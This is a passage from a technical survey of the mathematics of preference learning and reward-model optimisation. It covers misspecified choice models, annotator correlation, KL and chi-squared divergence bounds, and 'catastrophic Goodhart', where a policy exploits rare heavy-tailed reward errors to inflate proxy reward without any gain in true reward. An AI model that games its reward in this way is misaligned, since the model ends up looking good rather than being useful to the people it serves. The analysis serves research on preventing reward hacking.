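If the analyst uses the wrong choice model, even uncorrupted labels have means that differ from the ones the model assumes. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood then converges to the reward that minimises the average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. The learned reward therefore depends on the choice of pairs as well as on people's preferences.

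Suppose people's choices follow the Cauchy link. Response A has reward 10, B has 8, M has 4 and C has 0. People compare only A with C, B with M, and M with C. The fitted Bradley-Terry gap between A and C tends to 3.4. The fitted gaps between B and M and between M and C both tend to 2.5, which puts B 4.9 above C. The model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better and the fit reproduces every observed preference probability exactly.

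A balanced design prevents this. If people compare every pair equally often, a better response has a higher expected share of wins under any increasing link. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) ranks items by counting wins, without assuming a link, and proves that no other method can reduce the number of comparisons needed by more than a constant factor. A Bradley-Terry fit to balanced data ranks items in the same order as counting wins.

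Pukdee and colleagues also show that if, for each prompt, a developer draws the winning response from one source and the losing response independently from another, the preference probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two sources' probabilities for the response. It indicates which source probably wrote the response, which may not be what people value.

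With a restricted set of reward functions, a low logistic loss does not guarantee a correct order either. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider two responses so similar that every reward function in the set gives them nearly equal scores. A function that scores everything zero has almost the lowest possible loss on this pair, but it gets the order wrong under their rule for ties. They prove that no useful bound on ordering error in terms of the loss holds for all data distributions, and they propose requiring a minimum difference in score. Their counterexample uses only one such pair, so it rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that typical reward models fail.

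### Learning without knowing the link

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2026) avoid the link function by asking only which of two policies is better. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters. It then generates N pairs of batches, with D trajectories per batch and one batch in each pair from each policy. A person or other judge picks the better batch in each pair. If the new policy wins the majority, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction.

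The theorem assumes that the probability of preferring a batch is a smooth, increasing and symmetric function of the difference in average return, with a positive slope s at zero. A policy's value must also vary smoothly with its parameters. After T updates, the expected size of the value's gradient is at most of order

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√s · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D)

up to logarithms, where d is the number of policy parameters and H the number of steps. The last term contains ε_D, the smallest difference in value that the judge can reliably detect from batches of size D, which is at most of order H/√D. Since the two policies are always close, the bound contains the slope at zero and not γ, so the exponential cost of a large reward range does not appear.

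The guarantee is weaker than those for known links. A small gradient means that no small change to the policy helps much, but a much better policy may still exist. The rates are slow, since halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels per update, and the factor √d is large for a neural network with millions of parameters.

The result is compatible with the proof by Wang, Liu and Jin that an unknown link can hide the best policy, because it relies on comparisons between batches of trajectories. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 8, but under Bradley-Terry choices the first wins about 60% of comparisons between single trajectories. When the judge compares the averages of batches of ten, the second wins about 80%. The judge's ability to compare averages therefore provides information about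 which policy is better on average that single comparisons leave out. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not judge the average of a large batch accurately.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on simulated robots with D = 1, N = 1 and artificial judges. Its final return on the HalfCheetah task was 1,589 when the judge used a logistic link and 1,542 when the judge used a linear one. Under the same change, the return of an earlier method, which assumes a logistic link to convert preferences into reward differences, fell from 1,734 to 1,346. They explain that with the wrong link, the earlier method still updates in the right direction but with the wrong step size.

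Sign-SZPO produces a policy but no reward function, which is a drawback if a developer wants to reuse the reward for another policy or set a KL penalty. The best policy under such a penalty depends on reward magnitudes. Halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling τ, even though the order of the responses does not change.

### Labels from the same annotator

The theorems on flips and corruption assume that the original labels are independent given the pairs. In practice one person often labels many pairs, and that person's tastes affect all of them. Suppose each annotator gives m labels and the residuals of any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ. The variance of the average over n labels is then the usual variance times

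1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 100 annotators each give 50 labels, and labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average label is 5.9 times what it would be with independent labels, so the 5,000 labels are equivalent to about 850 independent ones.

| Labels from each of 100 annotators | Total labels | Variance factor at ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
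| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5.9 | 847 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 50.9 | 982 |

Labels from one annotator are worth fewer than 1/ρ independent labels (10 in this example), no matter how many the annotator gives. Recruiting more annotators avoids this limit.

In the proof for linear rewards, the same factor multiplies the bound on the expected squared size of the gradient. This factor is a worst case, which occurs when an annotator's shared taste matches a feature. For instance, an annotator who likes long answers pushes the weight on length in the same direction with every label. Randomly swapping the order of the responses does not help, because the residual and the feature difference change sign together. The loss is smaller if an annotator's pairs differ in unrelated features.

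High-confidence guarantees need more care because correlation alone does not determine the tail of a sum. A safe approach is to treat each annotator's average as one variable in [0, 1] and assume that annotators are independent of each other. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with the number of annotators as the sample size. Meeting the standard of 0.05 accuracy with 95% confidence takes 738 annotators, however many labels each provides.

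This calculation also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. If they are not, the labels again have the wrong mean, and adding annotators from the same pool does not correct it. In the extreme case, a single judge, human or language model, supplies every label. More labels then give a more precise estimate of that judge's preferences, including any bias.

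## Bounds and counterexamples for optimising a learned reward

Optimisation favours responses with high proxy rewards, so an error on a response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts can matter more than the average error. These proofs therefore depend on the tail of the reward, or of the reward error, over responses from the reference policy. They do not directly use the distribution of the labels.

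### A bound from the moment generating function

Let X be any number that depends on the response, and let m be its average under the reference policy π₀. Define

ψ(s) = log E over π₀ of [exp(s(X − m))]

which is the logarithm of the moment generating function of X − m. For every policy π and every s above 0,

(average of X under π) − m ≤ (KL(π ‖ π₀) + ψ(s)) / s

The proof compares π with a tilted policy, which gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(sX(y)). The KL divergence of π from the tilted policy is KL(π ‖ π₀) − s·(rise in the average of X) + ψ(s). A KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging this expression gives the bound. The two sides are equal if π is the tilted policy.

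If X has variance proxy σ², then ψ(s) is at most σ²s²/2, and the right-hand side is at most KL/s + σ²s/2. This is smallest at s = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals

σ√(2·KL)

Mroueh states this result for rewards. With σ = 1, the rise is at most 0.2 when the KL divergence is 0.02, and at most 4 when it is 8. For a normally distributed reward, the tilted policy achieves the bound, so no tighter bound holds under this assumption.

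The bound also covers best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 5.9, so the average reward can rise by at most 3.44σ. If rewards are normally distributed, it rises by 3.24σ.

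### Reward gains and reward errors

Applied to the reward, the bound limits how much the reward can improve. Mroueh points out that this limit holds for every policy, so a better algorithm cannot exceed it, and that a reference policy whose rewards have a heavier tail would raise it.

Applied to the reward error, the same bound is a safety guarantee. The true reward is the proxy reward minus the error, so

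rise in true reward ≥ rise in proxy reward − σₑ√(2·KL)

where σₑ² is the variance proxy of the error. Suppose σₑ is 0.5, the KL divergence is 8, and the average proxy reward has risen by 3.5. The error accounts for at most 2 of that, so the true reward has risen by at least 1.5. The error may depend on the true reward in any way. A developer can measure the proxy's rise and estimate the KL divergence from samples, but σₑ is a property of the extreme tail of an unobserved quantity, and no finite sample can confirm it.

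A heavier upper tail is thus desirable in the true reward but dangerous in the error, and an optimiser that receives only their sum cannot distinguish gains in one from gains in the other.

Applying the bound to the negative of the true reward also shows that the average true reward can fall by at most σ√(2·KL), however bad the proxy is. This requires the true reward to have a light lower tail under the reference policy, meaning that the policy almost never produces catastrophically bad responses.

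Mroueh uses a related argument to explain why true reward often rises and then falls during optimisation. Mroueh assumes that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence, with slope δ, so the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2·KL) − δ·KL. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, this limit peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 2 and returns to zero at 8. The calculation treats two KL divergences as equal, although one is for the policy that is best for the proxy and the other is for the policy that is best for the true reward. The formula also describes the pattern more than it explains it, because the decline follows almost immediately from the assumed growth in overestimation.

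For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh uses the sub-gamma condition. It requires ψ(s) to be at most σ²s²/(2(1 − cs)) for s between 0 and 1/c, and the limit on the rise becomes

σ√(2·KL) + c·KL

An exponential variable with mean 1 meets the condition with σ = c = 1. At a KL divergence of 8, the formula limits the rise in the mean to 12, and the tilted policy achieves a rise of 10.4. The mean of a normal variable with the same variance could rise by at most 4.

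The sub-gamma version also helps connect the two stages. By Bernstein's inequality, an error with variance v that never exceeds its mean by more than b is sub-gamma on its upper side with σ² = v and c = b/3. Suppose the labels have reduced v to 0.01 and b is 5. At a KL divergence of 0.1, the average error can rise by at most 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21. More labels shrink the 0.04, which comes from the variance. The 0.17 comes from the largest possible error, and it shrinks only if the labels cover the responses where large errors occur.

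### How many comparisons a KL budget can use

None of these formulas contains the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that does. In their model, every possible response has an independent normal reward with mean μ and variance σ². Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain is then at most

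σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the same as the earlier bound. Aouad and colleagues use the assumption of normal rewards to replace the moment generating function with exp(s²σ²/2). This gives K/s + sσ²/2, which they then minimise.

To derive the limit from M, they observe that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Every other response has expected reward μ whatever the labels are, because the rewards are independent. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of zero and the deviations R − μ among the compared responses that suit the prompt. There are at most 2pM such responses on average, so the normal moment generating function limits this expected maximum to log(1 + 2pM)/s + sσ²/2, and minimising over s completes the proof. Both steps use only the variance proxy, so the upper bound extends to any independent sub-Gaussian rewards with a common mean. With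 exponential tails, the same steps would give a limit that grows like log M instead of √log M.

In this model, adding more labels only slightly increases the gain they can support. With p = 0.01, that gain is at most 4.17σ for 300,000 comparisons and 4.33σ for 600,000.

A construction asymptotically comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. It picks about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and ranks them by their share of wins. The policy then draws a random subset of about e^K suitable responses and takes the highest-ranked one. As the budgets grow, the gain approaches σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Bradley-Terry noise in the labels does not change this limit, though it changes the constant for small datasets. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM).

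Independence between responses matters here as much as the tail does, because it rules out generalisation. A label gives no information about responses outside its pair. With the linear rewards of Zhu and colleagues, enough labels would determine the ranking of every response, and only K would limit the gain. Because the proxy in the construction is the expected true reward given the labels, optimising it never lowers the average true reward. The theorem therefore predicts a plateau at large K and cannot account for a decline.

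Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the "true" reward and the labels, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The training data came from 1,000 chat prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average true reward for any n. They also reweighted the same responses exponentially, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. The table gives R², the share of variation explained, for straight-line fits to four functions of M.

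| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, Bradley-Terry, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, Bradley-Terry, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, reweighted | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly exclude growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √log M from log M, because each is almost a linear function of the other over this range. Paired tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest one. Exponential tails would give log M, so the fits are weak evidence about the tail of the reward. Aouad and colleagues examined the true rewards on four prompts and found that all four distributions were not quite normal and were skewed towards low values.

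The experiment also increased M only by adding prompts, so it does not show what happens when people compare more responses to the same prompts. It used no human labels and did not train a policy.

### A large reward error at almost no KL cost

If the error is heavy-tailed, the safety guarantee no longer holds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

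Their construction raises the probability of values above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, by multiplying the probabilities of all values above t by one factor and those of all values below t by another. Values above t average more than t, so they contribute more than c to the new mean. As t grows, the mean therefore rises by at least c in the limit.

Take an error that exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in a million responses, and the new policy does so once in a hundred. The KL divergence is

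0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08

At t = 1,000,000, the probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵, and the KL divergence is only 0.00015. In both cases the mean rises by at least 10, and the exact rise is almost 20 because the values above t average 2t.

The table shows the KL cost of the same construction for other tails. The normal and exponential variables are in standard form.

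| Probability of exceeding t | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Exponential, exp(−t) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.0099 |
| t⁻² | 0.60 | 0.082 | 0.00015 |

For large t, the KL divergence is close to (10/t) times the logarithm of 1/(probability of exceeding t). It goes to zero exactly when that logarithm grows more slowly than t, which is the definition of a heavy tail. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows at the same rate as t, and the KL divergence approaches 10. For light tails, this construction does not give the smallest KL divergence. The tilted policy raises the mean by 10 with a KL divergence of 50 for a normal variable and 7.6 for an exponential variable.

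The earlier proof fails at the same boundary. With the tail t⁻² and any s > 0, the expected value of exp(sX) is at least exp(st)/t² for every threshold t. This lower bound grows without limit as t increases, so the moment generating function is infinite for every positive s. The bound (KL + ψ(s))/s is therefore also infinite, even when the KL divergence is tiny. An exponential variable with mean 1 has a finite moment generating function for s below 1, and one positive s in that range is enough for a finite bound.

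### What happens to the true reward

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. With a variance proxy of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.00015, the bound at the start of this section limits the change to 0.017. In the worked example, the proxy reward therefore rises by almost 20 while the true reward stays nearly the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that a policy earns a very high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy.

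If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence does not keep its average near the average under the reference policy. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post presenting the same theorems, the author notes that true reward and error could then each go to plus or minus infinity.

Theorem 3 extends the construction from distributions of numbers to language models. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on that response's reward. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy equals that between their reward distributions. The probabilities of complete responses then determine the new policy's probability for each next token. The proof requires the text so far to determine the rest of the process,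 which holds when the model simply appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. The resulting policy usually behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but very rarely produces a response with an enormous reward.

The problem remains even when labels are accurate. For example, an error that exceeds t with probability (0.1/t)³ for t above 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.087. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000,000 to 10⁻⁵ adds 15 to the average error, with a KL divergence of only 0.0004 from the original distribution. A first-stage guarantee that limits only the mean squared error therefore does not prevent this increase in the second stage. The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues exclude this example because their limits on features and weights bound every error.

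### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward under the best KL-penalised policy rises without limit as the penalty weight τ goes to zero.

This follows from the formula for the best policy, whose factor exp(proxy/τ) equals exp(true reward/τ) times exp(error/τ). When the true reward and the error are independent, the error factor does not change the distribution of the true reward, so the average true reward is the same as if the developer had optimised the true reward itself with the same τ. The error only adds to the KL divergence. If both are standard normal and τ = 0.5, the average of each rises by 2 and the KL divergence is 4. Optimising the true reward alone to the same KL divergence would have raised its average by 2.83.

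The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. An exponential variable counts as light-tailed, but its moment generating function is infinite beyond a certain point, so for small enough τ no best policy exists. Taking τ to zero makes sense only if the moment generating function is finite everywhere, as it is for normal variables.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a simpler model of optimisation from the authors' earlier blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. The optimiser picks at random among all responses whose proxy reward is at least t. Theorem 5 assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, satisfies a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward. The average true reward of the selected responses then returns to its reference average as t grows. Theorem 6 assumes instead that the error is independent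 and its tail falls faster than every exponential. The average true reward then rises without limit as t grows.

Suppose the true reward is standard normal. With an independent standard normal error, responses whose proxy reward is at least 10 have an average true reward of about 5.1. With the t⁻² error, almost every response that reaches this threshold does so because of its error, so the average true reward is about 0.2. At a threshold of 100, it falls to 0.02.

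El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model of selection and find a similar dependence on the error's tail. In their first case, the true reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error is independent and exponential. Beyond a certain threshold, stricter selection does not change the average true reward. If the error has a mean of 0.1, for example, that average stays at 0.90.

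With a power-law error, stricter selection lowers the average true reward of the selected responses. Suppose the error is at least 0.01 and exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5. The average true reward is 0.98 at a proxy threshold of 1.01, 0.64 at a threshold of 2 and 0.52 at a threshold of 11. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches 0.5, its value without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how strict selection can safely be in these cases. If the true and proxy rewards have a correlation of 0.99, they warn against selecting less than about the top 14% when the error follows a power law. For normal errors, their approximation allows selection down to about the top 2 in 100 billion. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they show how little can be inferred about the best-scoring responses from an overall correlation. When both the true reward and the error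 follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true reward does, the proxy is an excellent guide among the top responses.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence between the error and the true reward is doubtful for a learned reward model. Flattering the reader or padding an argument may make a response worse while also raising its score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption seems to fail in practice, and they show that it is hard to weaken. In their counterexample, the true reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every value of V, yet almost all responses with very high proxy rewards have V between −1 and 1. The average true reward of the selected responses therefore stays bounded however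 strict the selection is. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0. The correct limit is 1, because within that interval a higher V makes a high threshold much easier to pass, but the average is still bounded.

Dependence between the true reward and the error is less harmful when the two are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows any covariance between them. If the true reward has a larger variance than the error, its average among the selected responses still grows in proportion to the threshold. The paper calls this case benign because the true reward keeps rising even as its correlation with the proxy reward among those responses goes to zero.

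When the error in a learned reward is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward, selecting responses with a high proxy reward can be worse than selecting at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the true reward is exponential with mean 1 and the largest errors occur on responses with the lowest true reward. In one version, the error exceeds x with probability x⁻². Among responses with a proxy reward above 100, the average true reward is about 0.0001, close to the minimum of zero. If the error had the same tail but were independent of the true reward, the average would be about 1.02. Knowing the tail of the error is therefore not enough to determine whether the selected responses are about average or far below it.

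In this family of examples, a lighter error tail makes the outcome worse. If the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³, the average true reward falls to about 0.000001 at the same threshold, because a given large error occurs only when the true reward is even closer to zero. This result is specific to the form of dependence that Majka and El-Mhamdi chose, so it does not show that heavier tails are better in general.

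El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited. In their example, the true reward has no lower limit, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is heavier for worse responses. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward goes to minus infinity. The reward model would still pass checks that it is unbiased and equally accurate on good and bad responses.

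Dependence between the error and the true reward may also explain an apparent conflict with experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that strong optimisation of small reward models lowers true reward, but under Theorem 4 true reward should keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They think the error in such models depends on the true reward, but say the models in the 2023 experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

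The safety guarantee σₑ√(2·KL) holds under any form of dependence. It becomes uninformative in the counterexample with a normal true reward, because at high proxy rewards nearly all of the increase in the proxy comes from the error.

### Whether training finds the bad policies

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but not that an optimiser will reach them. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, so many sequences of policies improve it without limit. Kwa and colleagues write that the KL divergence could go to zero during training, which would be catastrophic Goodhart. They consider it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence will both grow, in which case the true reward may grow too.

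They also describe a case in which the bad outcome is unavoidable. The developer maximises a bounded increasing function of the average proxy reward, minus a KL penalty. A policy can bring the bounded term close to its maximum while keeping the KL penalty near zero, so every nearly optimal policy must stay close to the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies hardly improve it. When the KL divergence is instead held at a fixed value, which is more common, they argue only informally that the optimiser would sacrifice quality to make rare errors more severe.

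An optimiser that learns from samples must encounter extreme responses before it can exploit them. With the t⁻² tail, a million samples from the reference policy contain on average one response with an error above 1,000, so a large training run could find the policy with a KL divergence of 0.08. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.00015 relies on errors above 1,000,000, which take about a trillion samples to find. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that rewards large enough to change the policy would also be easy to spot as outliers in training. The author accepted the criticism and revised a statement that the failure could be "impossible" to notice, replacing that word with "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods that optimise better or are harder for people to inspect.

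Best-of-n sampling does not produce the bad policies with low KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues show that if the reward has a sub-Weibull tail with index θ, the average reward of the best of n samples grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), while the KL divergence grows like log n. With the tail exp(−√t), the best of a million samples has an average reward of about 209 at a KL divergence of 12.8. This result does not cover power-law tails. With the tail t⁻², the average is about 1,770 for a million samples and grows like √n. Even when the proxy reward grows slowly, selection may not be useful, because if an independent error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, the best of many samples is probably selected because of its error, as in Theorem 5.

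With a small change to best-of-n sampling, the average reward can again grow without limit as n grows, while the KL divergence from a purely random pick never exceeds 1. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the selector takes the best of n samples with probability 1/log n and otherwise picks one at random. For a million samples whose rewards have the tail exp(−√t), the KL divergence is about 0.74, and the occasional best picks contribute about 15 to the average reward. For a normal reward with variance 1, a KL divergence of 1 could never raise the average by more than 1.41. The selector doesn't have to search for exotic responses beyond the samples it already has, though a developer would have no reason to use it.

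### Finite and clipped rewards

No real reward model has an infinite tail, because responses are limited in length and there are therefore finitely many of them. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

A maximum restores the sub-Gaussian bound, but the bound can be too loose to use. If the error lies in an interval of length 10,000, Hoeffding's lemma gives a variance proxy of 5,000², and the average error can rise by at most 5,000√(2·KL). To keep this bound below 10, the developer would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.000002. In the example with the t⁻² tail, a maximum of 10,000 leaves the policy for t = 1,000 almost unchanged.

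Developers can clip the proxy reward to lower its maximum. If they clip the t⁻² variable at 100, the construction needs a KL divergence of about 0.6 to raise the variable's average by 10, whereas an arbitrarily small divergence is enough without clipping. Clipping the proxy limits the upper tail of the error only if the true reward has no heavy lower tail, because a response with a very low true reward and a moderate proxy score still has a large error.

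Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, apparently without much harm. Where extreme outcomes matter, a different penalty, such as the Rényi or chi-squared divergence used in some proofs, may be preferable to clipping.

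## Proofs that survive under weaker tail conditions

A limit on the KL divergence does not control a heavy-tailed reward error, because a policy can multiply the probability of an extreme response many thousands of times at almost no cost. The chi-squared divergence charges for the square of the change:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E over π₀ of [(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²]

The χ² divergence equals exp(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, so bounding one also bounds the other. With the χ² divergence, finite variance of the reward error is enough for a guarantee.

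### Finite variance and the chi-squared divergence

Let e(y) be the reward error, with mean m and variance v under the reference policy π₀. The probability ratio π/π₀ averages 1 under π₀, so

(average error under π) − m = E over π₀ of [(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)(e(y) − m)]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side above by √(v · χ²). The argument doesn't use a moment generating function or an upper limit on the error, and the error may depend on the true reward in any way.

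Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1, which gives a variance of 0.75. In the construction of Kwa and colleagues, the policy raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t. At t = 1,000, this probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average error rises by 15 and the KL divergence is only 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or 100,000. As t increases, the chi-squared divergence grows like 100t, while the KL divergence goes to zero. Keeping the chi-squared divergence at 1 would limit the rise in average error to √0.75, or 0.87.

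The bound also connects the two stages of the standard procedure. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences is exactly 2v. Labels that reduce this error therefore reduce the possible overestimation at any fixed chi-squared divergence. The same does not hold at a fixed KL divergence, because rare, large errors can dominate the overestimation however small v is.

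Finite variance is also the weakest moment condition that works here. With the tail t⁻², the variance is infinite, and a policy can raise the average error without limit at a chi-squared divergence of 1. It does this by increasing each response's probability in proportion to its error, for errors up to some cap. The average error rises slowly as the cap grows. A cap of one million raises it by about 4.9, and doubling that rise takes a cap of around 10²¹.

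The chi-squared bound is loose when the policy moves far. For a standard normal error and the exponentially tilted policy with a KL divergence of 8, the average error rises by 4, which equals the sub-Gaussian bound. The chi-squared bound is about 3,000. Finite variance is also hard to check from data. In the t⁻³ example, errors that occur once in a thousand responses account for about a third of the variance.

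### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

A developer can subtract τ·χ² from the average proxy reward and choose the policy that maximises the result. For any number τ above 0,

√(v · χ²) ≤ τ·χ² + v/(4τ)

so the penalty covers all the possible overestimation except v/(4τ), whichever policy the optimiser picks. Now compare the chosen policy with any target policy π\*. The chosen policy has at least as high a penalised proxy value, and the proxy underestimates π\* by at most √(v · χ²(π\* ‖ π₀)). Adding the terms and choosing the best τ gives

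loss compared with π\* ≤ 2√(v · χ²(π\* ‖ π₀))

Suppose π\* picks uniformly from the best 10% of the reference policy's responses, so its chi-squared divergence from that policy is 9. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.6. Like the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, this approach requires coverage only of π\*, but here the developer does not have to construct a set of plausible rewards.

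Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea in χPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. When the policy multiplies a response's probability by z, DPO takes the response's reward to be τ·log z, while χPO takes it to be τ·(z + log z). Compared with leaving the probability unchanged, multiplying it by 100 at τ = 0.1 implies a reward advantage of 0.46 under DPO and 10.4 under χPO, so χPO needs the data to support a much larger reward difference before it changes the probability that much. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce some probabilities to zero, and the policy then no longer determines the rewards.

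Their main theorem assumes that

- labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, on pairs drawn from the reference policy;
- true rewards lie between 0 and R;
- the set of candidate policies contains the best policy under the combined chi-squared and KL penalty;
- the rewards that the candidate policies imply differ by at most V.

With a suitable τ, the loss compared with π\* is then at most of order

V·e^(2R) · √((1 + χ²(π\* ‖ π₀)) · log(N/δ) / n)

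where N is the number of candidate policies. V can be as small as 2R, and clipping enforces it in practice. The number of labels for a given loss therefore grows like R²e^(4R), with the same exponential factor as for XPO.

The theorem needs bounded rewards even though the chi-squared step does not. The proof uses the bound when it converts labels into reward differences, because the link function is nearly flat for large gaps. Replacing the KL penalty removes the tail assumption from the policy stage but not from the reward stage.

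An example from the paper shows the effect of changing the penalty under bounded rewards. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward 1/2, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the remaining response has reward 0. In about 14% of datasets, none of the n pairs includes either rare response, so the learner cannot tell from the labels which one is good. If it guesses wrong, with n = 1,000 and τ = 0.032, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad rare response more than 99.9% of the time and earns almost 0.5 less than the safe response would. The χPO policy gives the bad rare response about 0.8% of the time. A larger τ reduces the KL-penalised policy's loss but keeps it too close to the reference policy when the estimate is right. Huang and colleagues find that even with the best τ, DPO's loss in this example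 falls exponentially more slowly as n grows.

χPO's protection has a cost when the rare response really is good. If π\* always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts, 1 + χ² is one million, and the square root multiplies the bound by 1,000. The KL divergence of the same policy is 13.8. The best τ also depends on the coverage of π\*, which the developer does not know. A choice that works for every target replaces √(1 + χ²) with 1 + χ². If people's preferences do not follow any reward function, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one target policy. *SquareχPO*, a 2025 follow-up, *SquareχPO* (2025), adapts the method to private and corrupted labels.

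### Lower bounds on the true reward

The same inequality gives a guarantee in terms of correlation. Write ρ for the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both rewards in their own standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder with variance 1. The average remainder can rise by at most √χ², so

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ

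Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a lower bound on how much the true reward rises when a policy improves on a proxy reward. It requires the two rewards to have finite variances and a positive correlation under the reference policy, and the new policy may not do anything that the reference policy never does. For example, if the correlation is 0.9, the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is 4 and the proxy reward rises by 1.5 standard deviations, then the true reward rises by at least about 0.70 standard deviations.

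Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. If g is the gain in proxy reward, their bound is

gain in true reward ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

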